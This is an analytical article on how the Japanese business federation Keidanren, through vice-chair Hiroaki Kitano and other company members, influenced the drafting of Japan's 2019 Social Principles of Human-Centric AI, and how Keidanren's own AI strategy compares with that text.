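# Keidanren and the drafting of Japan's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (2019)

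## The principles, the council that wrote them and the seats held by business

The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (the Social Principles) set out how Japanese society should prepare for and use artificial intelligence. The Japanese government adopted them on 29 March 2019. They are not binding, and they contain no penalties and create no regulator, but officials have continued to use them. 飯野 (2024), in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, an economy ministry briefing on Japan's 2024 guidelines for AI businesses, lists them among the guidelines' predecessors.

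A council of 25 people drafted the text. Its vice-chair, Hiroaki Kitano, ran Sony Computer Science Laboratories, but the official member list first identifies him as the leader of a task force on the use of AI at Keidanren, Japan's largest business federation. Keidanren therefore had a named representative among the leaders of the council that wrote the government's position on AI, while the federation was also writing its own. The council's published minutes help show whether this changed the text.

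Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, had 1,412 companies, 109 nationwide industry associations and 47 regional economic organisations as members on 1 April 2019, according to its *Annual Report 2019* (2019). It gets its members to agree on a position and then takes that position to politicians, officials, unions and the public. The original federation dates from 1946. In 2002 it merged with Nikkeiren, which employers had founded in 1948 to deal with labour relations, so Keidanren now represents big companies as employers as well as producers. Its chairman in 2019 was Hiroaki Nakanishi of Hitachi.

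### What the text contains

Society 5.0 is the first of two terms that run through the whole document. The Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* defines it in a footnote as the society that Japan aims for after the information society, which is the fourth, following hunting, farming and industrial societies. Society 5.0 uses AI, connected devices and robotics to create new value, and people in it can pursue their own well-being while respecting that of others. The term is the government's, but Keidanren had adopted it too. Keidanren's annual report repeatedly uses the slogan "Society 5.0 for SDGs", which ties the idea to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. A mention of Society 5.0 in both a Keidanren paper and a government paper therefore doesn't prove that either borrowed from the other.

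The other term, AI-Ready, describes a society that has made the changes it needs to get the most out of AI, and either already enjoys the benefits or could adopt AI immediately when needed. Under the Social Principles, individuals should know enough about AI to use it at work and in daily life, companies should plan their strategies on the assumption that they will use it, and all information should be in a digital form that AI can analyse. The Social Principles define AI itself very broadly, as "highly complex information systems in general".

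The text starts from three values. Dignity means that people use AI as a tool, without depending on it too much and without others using it to control them. Diversity and inclusion means that people of different backgrounds can each pursue their own well-being. Sustainability covers new businesses as well as social disparities and climate change. The drafters then name five areas in which society has to change (human potential, social systems, industrial structures, innovation systems and governance) and come to the seven social principles:

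1. Human-centric: AI must not infringe the fundamental rights in the Constitution and international standards, and people decide for themselves how to use it.
2. Education and literacy: everyone should have an equal chance to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science, and policy makers and managers need an accurate understanding of AI too.
3. Privacy protection: AI that uses personal data must not infringe anyone's freedom, dignity or equality, with more protection for more sensitive data.
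4. Security: society should weigh the benefits of AI against its new risks, promote research on those risks, and avoid relying on one or a few types of AI.
5. Fair competition: no country or company should exploit a dominant position in AI to collect data unfairly.
6. Fairness, accountability and transparency: AI should treat people without unjustified discrimination, and people should get explanations that suit the case, for example of when AI is in use and where its data came from.
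7. Innovation: universities, research institutes and companies should work together as equals, data should be usable across borders, and the government must reform regulations that stand in the way.

The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI addresses these seven principles to "society (especially state legislative and administrative bodies)", though some, such as fair competition, also apply directly to companies. The rules meant specifically for AI developers and operators belong to a separate tier, the "R&D and Utilization Principles", which takes up two short paragraphs. It says only that developers and business operators should establish their own principles, based on the document's values and the seven social principles, and comply with them. This left companies and their associations a good deal of discretion. Keidanren had published its AI Utilization Strategy, a proposal on how companies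 should use AI, five weeks earlier.

The phrase "non-regulatory, non-binding framework" comes from the same two paragraphs. There, the Social Principles observe that many countries and companies were discussing principles for developing and using AI, and call for an early international consensus, with countries sharing the results in a framework of that kind. The phrase therefore refers to international rules for developers and operators. Within Japan, the Social Principles are non-binding because they are a policy statement with no statute behind them. They use the word "must" most forcefully on human rights, where the Constitution already supplies the legal force. The conclusion asks the government to reflect the principles in its policies and to revise the principles as technology and society change. Any constraint on companies would come mostly through those policies.

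### Two councils, one membership

The same 25 people worked on the text in two successive bodies. Officials of bureau-chief rank from the Cabinet Office and five ministries set up the first, the Review Council, in April 2018 under the government's existing Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council. 内閣府's *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議 運営要綱* (2018), the Cabinet Office's operating rules for the Review Council, directed it to write principles that Japan could take to international discussions such as those at the G7 and OECD. The Review Council met eight times between May and December 2018.

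The officials also named three pieces of Japanese work for the members to draw on. The communications ministry's draft guidelines for AI developers and the ethical guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, an academic society, both dated from 2017. The third piece, Keidanren's principles for using AI, was marked "under consideration" because the Keidanren task force had started only in January 2018. Keidanren's unfinished work was therefore an official input to the Social Principles before the Review Council had met.

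On 15 February 2019 the government moved the work to a higher level, and a new body, the Council, took over from the Review Council. The Council sat under the government's AI Strategy Expert Meeting and had to propose its text to the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a body of ministers chaired by the chief cabinet secretary. According to the minutes of the Council's 28 February meeting, 内閣府's *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議議事録* (2019), a Cabinet Office official explained the change by saying that the office wanted the principles to become the government's unified view. The change mattered because several ministries already had their own AI guidelines, and a paper from a technology advisory body could easily have become one more. The ministers adopted the text six weeks after the move.

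### The chair and his vice-chair

Osamu Sudoh, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired both bodies. Yuichiro Anzai, the head of the Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council, had appointed him, and Sudoh chose Kitano as his vice-chair, as the operating rules allowed. A Cabinet Office official told the members this at their first meeting on 8 May 2018, according to the minutes, 内閣府's *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018). Sudoh already chaired the communications ministry's own AI council, and 総務省's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議及び分科会構成員一覧*, a member list from that ministry, includes at least four other members of the Review Council.

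The vice-chair's duties were to assist the chair and to call and run meetings in his absence. On 28 February 2019 Sudoh was away, so Kitano chaired the session in which the members went through the public comments on the draft.

The member list identifies Kitano first as head of Keidanren's task force on AI principles, under its committee on new industry and technology, and second as president of Sony Computer Science Laboratories. Sudoh opened the first meeting by introducing him as "Kitano of Sony". Later in the meeting, Kitano said he would speak from Keidanren's standpoint and described the task force and its aim of an "AI-Ready Japan". He also mentioned that he took part, for Sony, in the Partnership on AI, a group that American technology companies had started. Because he held both roles, only the remarks he made in Keidanren's name or about its task force can safely be counted as Keidanren's.

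### Counting the seats

Several members held more than one post, so any count depends on how they are classified. Anyone with a company post counts here as a company member, even if the list also gives a university post. Everyone else counts under the affiliation that the Cabinet Office gives in the final English text.

| Affiliation | Seats | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 11 | Kitano (Sony Computer Science Laboratories), Ataka (Yahoo Japan), Iwamoto (NTT Data), Urakawa (Sompo Japan Nipponkoa), Takahara (Toyota), Takeda (Hitachi), Naganuma (NEC), Maruyama (Preferred Networks), Kanai (Araya), Yamakawa (Dwango), Niori (manma) |
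| University only | 6 | Sudoh, Ema, Kuniyoshi and Hori (Tokyo), Ohya (Keio), Hirano (Chuo) |
| Public research institute | 4 | Kidawara (communications technology), Sekiguchi (industrial technology), Nakagawa (RIKEN), Higuchi (statistical mathematics) |
| Association or group | 3 | Hatori (Japan Medical Association), Matsuo (Japan Deep Learning Association), Kondo (a study group on technology for the elderly) |
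| Law firm | 1 | Fukuoka (Nishimura & Asahi) |

Companies held the largest bloc of seats, at 44 per cent. Counting the law firm partner with them brings the total to 12, still one short of a majority. Kazuto Ataka also taught at Keio University and Isamu Takahara at the University of Tsukuba. If both are counted as academics, the company members fall to nine and the university members rise to eight. Yutaka Matsuo is hard to classify either way, since he represented the Japan Deep Learning Association but also had a laboratory at the University of Tokyo.

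Of the eleven council members from companies, only Kitano held a seat in Keidanren's name. Some of the others came from Keidanren member companies. The federation's officers in May 2019 included executives of Hitachi, Toyota, NEC and NTT, the parent of NTT Data. Executives of Sony Group and Sompo Japan appear in Keidanren's *Chairman & Vice Chairs of the Board of Councillors*, but that list is later and so is weaker evidence of membership in 2018.

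The officer lists do not show whether the smaller companies belonged to Keidanren. Size may have kept some of them out. *Amazon Japan, Mercari join Japan's top business lobby Keidanren* (The Japan Times, 2018) reports that Keidanren admitted only companies with net assets of at least ¥1 billion (about $8.8 million) until November 2018, when it cut the threshold to ¥100 million. By then the Review Council had nearly finished its meetings. Without further evidence, Preferred Networks, Araya, Dwango and manma should therefore not be counted as Keidanren members.

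Belonging to Keidanren is weaker evidence of a tie to its AI policy than working on its task force, because a company can be a member and take no interest in that policy. At the first meeting, Ataka proposed an idea he was developing with Kitano and others on the task force, and the man standing in for Sompo's member mentioned that his company shared its experience of AI there. Kitano told the Council in February 2019 that many of its members also sat on the task force, but he gave no number. The Council therefore had at least one official Keidanren seat and two other members whose companies were helping to write Keidanren's own principles.

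### Who was missing

No trade union had a seat, although Keidanren represents employers in Japanese labour relations and the text deals directly with work, including AI that replaces parts of human labour, flexible working and the retraining of adults. Consumer organisations had no seat either. Noriko Kondo's study group on technology for older people came closest to representing ordinary users, and patients were represented at best by the doctors' association. The communications ministry's AI council shows that officials could have chosen differently. 総務省's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員*, a later list of that council's members, includes the secretary general of the Housewives' Association, a consumer group, alongside executives from NEC and IBM Japan. Women held four of the 25 seats on the council that drafted the Social Principles. The Social Principles state that the governance of AI should include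 people who find it hard to make their opinions heard.

Foreign technology companies had no member on the Council until after the government adopted the text. By December 2020, an IBM Japan executive had joined and the members from Toyota and Preferred Networks had left, according to the list attached to 内閣府's *「人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議」の設置について* (2019), the decision that founded the Council.

内閣府's *「人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議」議長、副議長及び構成員について* (2023) lists Kitano as still vice-chair on 1 April 2023, with his Keidanren post still first, now under the task force's newer name. It is unclear whether the seat belonged to Keidanren or to him. The Japan Medical Association's seat had passed from one of its executives to another by 2023, which suggests that it belonged to the organisation, but Kitano kept his seat throughout, so there is no similar evidence for Keidanren. He also joined the expert panel on AI strategy that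 the government later formed. The panel's member list, 内閣府's *人工知能戦略専門調査会 委員名簿*, describes him as a technology fellow of Sony Group and gives no Keidanren title.

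## How the text was argued over and revised

### Whether Japan had to win

At the Review Council's first meeting, on 8 May 2018, members disagreed about what a set of principles was for. According to the Cabinet Office (内閣府) minutes, Kitano, speaking for Keidanren, said that if Japan did not win in business, anything else they discussed was pointless. Japan could publish any ethical guidelines it liked, he argued, but if it ended up using American or Chinese platforms, it would have to do things their way. He compared the country to a football team losing 5–0 in the away leg.

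Kitano therefore rejected regulation for its own sake, though he did not argue against safeguards. Keidanren's task force began from the aim of spreading AI's benefits as fast as possible, then asked what guarantees on ethics and safety this would require.

Others shared Keidanren's view. Just before Kitano spoke, Yutaka Matsuo of the Japan Deep Learning Association had said that ethics work meant little unless Japan won in industry, and the members from Araya and Sompo later agreed. Other companies took different positions. Yusuke Doi, standing in for Hiroshi Maruyama of Preferred Networks, said Japan was not behind if AI meant adding machine learning to technology it already had. Haruo Takeda of Hitachi wanted principles that both the United States and China could accept, because otherwise they would be a Japanese strategy rather than a set of principles. He added that the principles should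 leave Japan better off, though it probably couldn't say so openly.

Koichi Hori, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, objected that the members had little need to discuss whether Japan won or lost. The text was meant for an international audience, so he thought they should ask what humanity needed instead.

Takehiro Ohya, a legal philosopher at Keio University, took up regulation first, using the word for everything from binding law to self-regulation. He warned against being too wary of law. If something goes wrong in a field without rules, he argued, a democratic public may demand very strict ones that are hard to loosen later. His example was the aviation rules on drones. He said an early law, light enough not to put developers off, can prevent this. Kitano accepted at least part of the argument, since he said in his closing remarks that the members should quickly work out how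 to avoid a repeat of the drone case.

Ohya returned to the subject of competition later in the meeting. He agreed that Japanese industrial policy needed results, but said other countries would ignore principles that Japan proposed in order to help its own industry. He suggested writing the principles in attractive, general language while making them as favourable to Japan as possible. He therefore disagreed with Kitano mostly about presentation, whereas Hori disagreed with Kitano about the aim.

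The drafts moved towards Ohya's solution. According to 内閣府's minutes of 5 July 2018, the secretariat's first outline listed industrial competitiveness among the ideals and repeated the argument that ideals were useless without it. Kitano said at the same meeting that Japan needed to settle the ethics so that it could run at full speed. By the next meeting, the outline described Japan becoming a "model country" that would attract the world's talent and money. Hori found the mention of money undignified, according to 内閣府's minutes of 31 July 2018, and suggested a country that offers solutions to the world's problems. Kazuto Ataka of Yahoo Japan replied that Japan did want these things, whatever the wording.

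The secretariat rewrote the sentence along the lines Hori had suggested. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of 5 September 2018, an official explained that the new version was still meant to attract talent and investment to Japan, though it no longer said so explicitly. The adopted text does not include winning or competitiveness among its three values or seven principles.

### How "AI-Ready" became the vision

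Keidanren's influence is easier to see in the term "AI-Ready". At the first meeting, Kitano reported that the task force was working towards an "AI-Ready Japan", because new technology achieves little if organisations and society stay as they are. Ataka then proposed that Japan offer the world an "AI-Ready planet", an idea he credited to the task force. Both remarks are in the Cabinet Office's May minutes.

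Two months later, the Review Council's third meeting had an agenda item on the vision of an AI-Ready society. In its outline, the secretariat asked what each group, from government to individual users, had to do to bring it about. By September the officials had arranged the text in three layers, with ideals at the top, the AI-Ready society as the vision in the middle and shared principles below. The adopted text keeps this order and uses the AI-Ready society as the heading for its five areas of change.

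The term therefore passed from the task force to the text in a few well-documented steps, but it succeeded partly because officials wanted something like it. In July Sudoh told the members that Anzai, the head of the parent council, and Hiroto Izumi, an adviser to the prime minister, had pressed for a more active strategy. The members and the secretariat also supplied much of what the term covers, such as changes to schools, hiring and data formats.

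Keidanren's wider framework was less successful. Kitano also led a newer Keidanren group on the future of society, and he presented its plan in July. In the plan, an AI-Ready society leads to opportunity, productivity and diversity, which in turn lead to happiness. Ryota Kanai of Araya liked having one goal at the top, because the secretariat's outline looked to him like one more list of AI principles. By the end of the month, Keidanren had changed the plan's middle step to diversity, creativity, productivity, safety and sustainability.

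Maruyama doubted that happiness belonged at the top. He argued in September that telling an optimising system to maximise happiness could produce a population that is happy but not free. Ohya had already said that happiness had to be compatible with people making their own decisions. Kitano agreed about freedom, and said that people could not pursue "diverse forms of happiness", as the draft described, without freedom and human rights. A member's written comment, which the secretariat read out in September, opposed adopting Keidanren's framework unchanged because the framework left out accountability.

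The adopted text names three values: dignity, diversity and sustainability. Only the last two match items on Keidanren's list, which also included productivity and creativity. The match on diversity is weak evidence of Keidanren's influence, because the secretariat's first outline already included diversity, and Hori had asked for more emphasis on it before Keidanren presented its longer list.

Company members' proposals could fail too. Ataka also wanted to ban the use of AI in weapons and to stop people from sharing advanced technical material in languages other than English, so that Chinese research would not stay out of reach. Neither idea is in the seven principles. He wanted to drop "human-centric" from the title because he thought it added nothing, since anything artificial is made by humans. Sudoh kept it because Europeans and Americans already used it.

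### Who wrote which part

The secretariat wrote the outlines, and individual members then drafted passages of the full text. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of 28 February 2019, Hiroshi Nakagawa of the research institute RIKEN said he had written the passage on privacy and co-written the one on education with Hinae Niori, who ran the company manma. Hori recalled that the reference to "technical means" in the section on governance came from Ohya's argument that the design of a system can control behaviour as well as law can. These remarks cover only part of the text. They show that academics and a small company's founder were among the drafters, but they do not show Kitano drafting any of the seven principles.

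Before the first meeting, Maruyama submitted a paper giving three possible meanings of AI: general intelligence like a cartoon robot's, automation through connected information systems, or statistical machine learning. In July he recommended the second and proposed that the members discuss a society that depends heavily on increasingly complex information systems. Hori agreed, because he expected other kinds of AI to appear soon and a definition based on machine learning would exclude them. The broad definition in the adopted text follows Maruyama's proposal, so a member from a company shaped it, but he did not speak for Keidanren.

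Maruyama also wanted some limit on technology that steers people's choices without their noticing. He suggested, as a starting point for discussion, that web pages designed to do this carry a warning like the one on cigarettes. The adopted text does not call for such a label, though it says that respecting dignity includes not using AI to control people. Maruyama may have strengthened that point, but an earlier Cabinet Office panel had already warned that AI could manipulate users' feelings and beliefs.

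### The public consultation

The government published the draft for comment from 15 January to 14 February 2019. It received 92 comments from ten organisations and 23 from eight individuals, according to the Cabinet Office's February minutes.

When officials presented the comments, they named only commenters from the technology industry: Intel, Salesforce, IBM Japan, Fujitsu, the electronics industry body JEITA and the global software industry body BSA. Others commented anonymously. Foreign technology companies had already had one chance to influence the text, when the Review Council invited Microsoft, IBM and Google to present their views in July 2018.

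Most of the organisations broadly supported the principles but asked for wording changes. Several thought the definition of AI was too broad. When the members met on 28 February, Shinichi Urakawa of the insurer Sompo Japan Nipponkoa suggested borrowing from the European Union's description of AI as systems that show intelligent behaviour. Kitano replied that it was unclear what counted as intelligent behaviour, and that almost every advanced system might soon contain AI anyway. The members left the question open, and the broad definition stayed.

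### The meeting of 28 February

Kitano, in the chair, presented Keidanren's AI Utilization Strategy before he took the members through the draft.

Fourteen of the 25 members attended the last discussion of the clauses or sent a stand-in. Eight of the 14 came from companies, which gave companies a majority they lacked on the full Council. The three legal specialists, Ohya, Susumu Hirano and Shinnosuke Fukuoka, knew most about how a clause might work as a rule, but they were absent. Arisa Ema, a social scientist, was also absent.

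Human intervention was the single safeguard argued over longest. JEITA had asked that people be able to step in where appropriate, depending on how mature the technology was and how it affected society, to prevent excessive automation. The secretariat noticed a similar idea in the European Union's draft guidelines, and an official gave the example of a stop button. The secretariat therefore added a clause to the human-centric principle calling it desirable to design systems so that a person could intervene and make a judgment.

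Kitano saw the reason for the clause but worried that if an AI system is more accurate than people, a person who steps in may make the result worse. He suggested a separate item about designs that allow intervention in some situations. Urakawa thought the existing text already covered the point. Nakagawa said that Europeans saw AI as a tool under complete human control, while the members had been discussing something closer to people and AI working together. Hori mentioned research on avoiding aircraft collisions, in which AI usually did better than people. Yutaka Hatori of the Japan Medical Association thought that the clause would be a step back from what the members had already agreed and that similar cases could arise in medicine.

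Kitano then put the objection more strongly, arguing that where a system's quality is guaranteed, insisting on a human role means accepting lower quality and, in some cases, deaths. The members restored the earlier wording. The adopted text says that people must decide for themselves how to use AI, but does not call for designs that let them intervene.

Kitano makes a good argument against a rule that a person must always have the final say, but JEITA had asked for much less, and the secretariat had only called such designs "desirable". A stop button can be useful even on a system that usually performs better than its operator, because the system may fail in some situations. Kitano suggested a clause limited to certain situations, which would have answered most of his objection, but nobody took it up.

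A business association had asked for the clause, which makes it less likely that big business was behind the removal of this safeguard. According to the Cabinet Office's July minutes, Microsoft had also told the Review Council that it always included people in its AI systems, and Google had said that it kept AI under appropriate human direction and control. On the other side, two academics and a doctor supported Kitano. He probably influenced the decision more than anyone else, since he made the central argument while chairing, but nothing in the minutes suggests that he was presenting a Keidanren position.

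By contrast, the members kept a strong warning about AI's limits. The draft on security said that AI could not always respond properly to rare events or deliberate attacks. One commenter advised against such an absolute statement, and the secretariat softened it. Tomoyuki Higuchi, a statistician, objected that the warning was there to stop people from trusting AI beyond its abilities. Kitano agreed, and the adopted text has the stronger version. This fits poorly with the decision on human intervention, because a person may need to take over during rare events.

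BSA had more success than JEITA. It proposed a sentence saying that where AI may increase the risk of harm to individuals, there should be arrangements to deal with that risk. Nakagawa had just accepted another addition to his privacy passage, saying that not all AI makes the use of personal data riskier. He thought BSA's sentence balanced the earlier addition, and Kitano agreed. The adopted text contains both.

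An anonymous company asked the drafters to protect trade secrets and confidential information alongside privacy and security when data is shared, and the secretariat added this to the draft. Kitano said that such protection was normal in any field and that the members had never discussed it. Nakagawa saw a political risk, because the United States and China were arguing about whether companies had to disclose their technology. Urakawa, speaking as a businessman, said it was hard even to define which of a company's data was secret. The members postponed the decision, and the adopted principle does not mention trade secrets.

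Several smaller requests also left a mark:

| Request | What happened on 28 February | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| An anonymous company and BSA said that uses of personal data differ in risk: recommending a novel needs less accuracy than predicting a loan default | Nakagawa accepted wording on the importance and sensitivity of the data | Stronger protection for more sensitive data |
| Fujitsu and BSA found the duty to explain AI too prescriptive | Members kept the duty; Hori proposed tying it to the use as well as the situation | Explanations must suit the case |
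| A commenter asked for data to move freely across borders | Nakagawa warned of a conflict with Japan's privacy law; members left the wording for later | Data should be usable across borders, with privacy and security protected |
| A commenter said that people who struggle to be heard are stakeholders too | Nakagawa and Niori reworded the sentence to include them | Governance should include these people |

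Company members sometimes tried to protect companies from obligations that nobody had clearly proposed. An individual had recommended using companies' existing management systems, and the secretariat added the term to the section on governance. Miho Naganuma of NEC warned that readers would think of formal ISO management standards and might expect the government to introduce them for AI. Hori and Urakawa also thought the term was in the wrong place, and the members removed it.

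### What happened after the meeting

Readers can use the minutes to trace changes of wording to particular arguments only up to the end of that meeting. By then, the members had not settled the definition of AI, trade secrets, data flows across borders or a request for the government to open up its own data. They had agreed on the general direction of the passage on explanations, but not on its exact wording. Kitano asked for emailed comments by about 7 March and said he would discuss the text closely with the members who had drafted it. He then asked the members to leave the final version to the chair and vice-chair.

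Kitano and Sudoh therefore made the final decisions on the points that the members had found hardest, and the minutes do not record their exchanges. Trade secrets stayed out of the adopted text and cross-border data flows were added, but comparing the texts can't show who decided this or why. The members' earlier arguments make some explanations more likely. Nakagawa, for example, had given a political reason for leaving trade secrets out, and Kitano had said that the text should match Japan's position on data at the G20.

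## Keidanren's own AI strategy compared with the government's principles

Keidanren published its AI Utilization Strategy on 19 February 2019. Nine days later, Kitano presented it to the Council and explained why the federation had written its own text even though many of the same people were working on the government's. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, he said that the Keidanren task force had discussed ethics for AI developers, but that various bodies had already published principles for developers and roughly agreed on them. The Council was covering states and international frameworks. Keidanren therefore concentrated on how companies should use AI and what industry should argue for.

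The task force's slides for the Review Council's first meeting, in May 2018, partly support this account. In them, Keidanren asked the task force to present Eastern and Japanese values abroad and to make industry's position clear at home, where the existing principles mostly took an academic view. The second aim became the strategy, but little of the first remained, since the Japanese qualities that Keidanren praised in the published version are industrial skills rather than ethical values.

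Kitano's claim about developers is harder to accept, because the Council treated the principles for developers as unsettled and left companies to write their own. Neither text therefore has detailed rules for developers.

### A strategy for winning

The Council's members had excluded the aim of winning from the government's principles. Keidanren's *AI Utilization Strategy* (2019) devotes a section to it, titled "How Japan Can Win".

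The argument is that AI was entering a second phase. Until then it had done best in limited areas and in online business, such as shopping and advertising. It was now moving into farming, medicine and machine tools, where companies need data from real workplaces and people who know how those workplaces run. Japan's big companies had both, but Kitano expected the American technology giants to enter the same markets from their online businesses, so he wanted Japanese companies to use their advantage quickly.

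Keidanren named three strengths: *suriawase* (the careful fitting together of parts, here of AI and the workplace), the skills of people on site, for example in looking after data, and the ability to run a whole system. Kitano gave the Council the example of a hospital, whose AI needs doctors to label data continuously. The labelling therefore has to be part of their normal work, with no extra burden and some incentive to do it. A company that only builds and delivers the AI system will not get this continuous labelling.

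Keidanren also called AI a public good and said that countries and companies with the technology are obliged to use it fully for society. Kitano argued that discussions that start with the negatives, such as privacy, can only end with people deciding not to use AI.

The strategy has five principles:

1. Use AI to achieve Society 5.0 and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.
2. Use AI for diversity and inclusion. Kitano's examples were support for foreign workers, parents at home with small children, people outside the cities, and older and disabled people.
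3. Make society, industries and companies AI-Ready.
4. Develop "trusted quality AI".
5. Promote an appropriate understanding of AI.

All five are things to do with AI, and none of them rules out a use of it.

### Five levels for companies

Kitano called the strategy's five-level scale for companies one of its main attractions. Keidanren describes each level by what a company's managers, specialists and other employees can do and by the state of its systems and data.

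At level 1, managers do not understand AI or how it will affect their industry. The company depends on outside contractors for its systems, staff work from experience and intuition, and collecting and combining data can take years. At level 3, managers have included AI in the business strategy and committed money to it. The company has enough specialists to develop its own AI, can expect to automate its existing work, and has begun to build data systems for analysis. At level 5, which Keidanren calls "AI-Powered", every employee understands the basics of mathematics, data and AI, the company turns everything into data and uses it in real time, and its executives are trying to transform the whole industry.

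A hypothetical pump maker in Nagoya illustrates level 2. Its president tells the staff that AI will change their industry, but the business plan does not mention AI. Two engineers have worked with a software firm to install a camera that finds cracks in metal parts. The company can analyse data from that production line, but it has none on how customers use its pumps. To reach level 3, the company would need its directors to write AI into the business strategy and fund it, and it would need specialists who could build systems themselves.

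Ethics is a small part of the scale. A company at level 2 has not yet resolved its problems with data and ethics, and Keidanren expects it to do so only as it moves up. The pump maker could therefore put its camera to full use before deciding, for example, whether managers may also use the pictures to judge the workers on the line. The scale is a guide to how well a company uses AI, so a high level is weak evidence that the company uses it responsibly.

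Kitano told the Council that the table had attracted a lot of interest and some criticism on social media. He defended it as a tool for motivating managers, and said companies that already understood the point could ignore it and get on with the work. The scale also had some use outside Keidanren's publications. Chukeiren (2020), the business federation for central Japan, referred companies to Keidanren's guidelines when discussing how to prepare for digital change.

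### "Trusted quality AI"

European officials were writing about "trustworthy AI" at the time. Kitano said Keidanren had added the word "quality" because AI from Japan should be better made as well as trustworthy. The term covers three kinds of requirement.

The first concerns the AI itself. Keidanren asked for AI that is fair, accountable and transparent, for research on explainable AI (systems whose results people can understand), and for honest communication with users about what AI is like. The second concerns data. Companies need to obtain and maintain good data, so Keidanren asked the government to open up public data in standard formats and companies to share data through contracts and reuse trained models. The third concerns operation. Keidanren wanted the whole system to be safe and dependable, with insurance for accidents and investigation of their causes.

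This approach treats ethics largely as part of making a good product, which helps explain why Keidanren advised companies to view the "social framework" as "a competitive strength, not a cost". The social framework consists of ethics training, internal AI rules, data policies and work with the government and users on the law. Kitano explained that companies could launch many earlier products by thinking only about technology and business. With AI, he said, if a company ignores ethics and data policy, its product will never reach practical use or will cause problems when it does.

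His argument is convincing where the buyer bears the risk, since a hospital, for example, has good reason to pay more for a diagnostic system its doctors can check. It is weaker where the risk falls on someone else. If an employer buys software to screen job applicants, the rejected applicants are not the customers, and the employer may prefer the cheaper system even if it is less fair. A rule can protect those applicants even when competition does not, and some of the Social Principles could be the basis for one.

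### The two texts side by side

| Subject | AI Utilization Strategy | Social Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Aims and vocabulary | Society 5.0, the UN goals, AI-Ready, diversity and inclusion, fairness, accountability and transparency, AI literacy, "AI engineering" | The same |
| Fundamental rights | Companies should consider human rights when they design products | AI must not infringe them |
| Fair competition | No principle | A principle, with limits on dominant companies and countries |
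| Companies' progress with AI | Five-level scale | No scale |
| Business strategy | How Japan can win with real-world AI | None |
| Liability | Emphasis on agreements between the parties | Responsibility of the "appropriate stakeholders" |

Most of these differences come from the documents' different audiences. A government has no need to tell companies which markets to enter, and a business federation cannot stop another country from collecting data unfairly. Keidanren and the government are also unlikely to have disagreed about fair competition, because limits on dominant companies would have restrained the American technology giants that Kitano saw as rivals. On 28 February, an official from the Council's secretariat told members that the European Union's draft had no principle on fair competition or innovation, so Japan could promote both as its own.

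The documents' different audiences explain less of the difference on human rights. Keidanren could have told its members not to infringe people's rights, but it asked them only to take human rights into account, along with privacy and security, from the design stage. A company could do that and still decide that the business case outweighed those rights. Keidanren's position is therefore weaker than the government's, though the two are compatible because the Constitution and other laws apply anyway.

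Keidanren's strategy and the Social Principles come closest to conflict over liability. Keidanren wanted companies to settle rights and liability through agreements between the parties. The Social Principles, in the Cabinet Office's English version, make the appropriate stakeholders in developing, delivering and using AI responsible for the consequences, "depending on the nature of the problem". The two positions are compatible when a factory buys a robot, because the factory and the manufacturer can agree in advance who pays if it breaks down. They are harder to reconcile when a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, who has signed no agreement. The better insurance Keidanren called for would help the pedestrian, but a contract between the companies would not settle what they owe the pedestrian. The Social Principles cover this case but do not specify who the appropriate stakeholder is.

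### Keidanren's position since 2023

Keidanren's list of its papers, *Policy Proposals Industrial Technology*, includes comments on the European Union's proposed AI Act, but the federation's next general statement on AI came after the release of ChatGPT. In Keidanren's *Using AI to Realize Society 5.0 for SDGs* (June 2023), the task force repeated its five principles from 2019 and called them "still universally applicable", but did not mention the Social Principles.

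The paper shows two changes in Keidanren's position. In 2019 Keidanren had hoped that Japan could win by applying AI in the real world. It now said that Japan was far behind in foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie systems such as ChatGPT, and needed to be able to develop its own. It also asked for clarity about who was responsible for what across the whole "AI ecosystem", including end users. This is closer to the Social Principles than its earlier emphasis on contracts, although it also suits developers and service providers, who would not have to make all the effort alone.

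Keidanren became more specific about regulation in October 2023. In the outline of its second strategy, *AI Utilization Strategy* (2023), it accepted that uses of AI that affect human life, human rights or the nature of society need appropriate regulation, but it opposed excessive restrictions on other uses. It also warned that if each country writes its own rules, some may be too strict or inconsistent with the rest, so it wanted Japan's rules to match those of other countries. The outline does not specify whether "regulation" means a new law or who would decide which uses need it. A system that ranks job applicants, for example, could be classed either way.

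This second strategy repeatedly uses the phrase "human-centric AI", which recalls the title of the Social Principles, but Keidanren gives it its own meaning. In the Japanese outline, Keidanren's *AI活用戦略 Ⅱ* (2023), it means using AI to build a society in which people live happily and no one is left behind. This is close to Keidanren's 2018 plan, which put happiness at the top, whereas the government's human-centric principle begins with fundamental rights.

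When the government began work on an AI law, Keidanren again had a seat on an official panel. The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), the minutes of a meeting on 4 February 2025, lists Miho Naganuma of NEC as the Keidanren member of the study group on AI rules. She had represented her company on the Council. The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) lists Kitano on a parallel panel for Sony Research, so by then people other than him could hold Keidanren's seat.

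At the February meeting, one member spoke for the business world in support of the interim report by two panels, AI戦略会議 and AI制度研究会, saying that it balanced innovation and risk. The report proposed a mix of laws and guidelines. The member wanted Japan to lead on global rules and make its own rules compatible with other countries'. The minutes don't name the speaker, but it was probably Naganuma, since the remark includes Keidanren's term "AI-Powered". Business gave up little by supporting the report, as the law that followed has no penalties, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026).

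The Cabinet Office's *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024) records similar requests from the AI companies ABEJA and Preferred Networks, which both preferred voluntary guidelines combined with existing laws. Preferred Networks wanted new legal rules only where the market failed to remove unethical AI. Keidanren's 2023 position was slightly more open to regulation, because it had accepted in advance that some uses need regulation.

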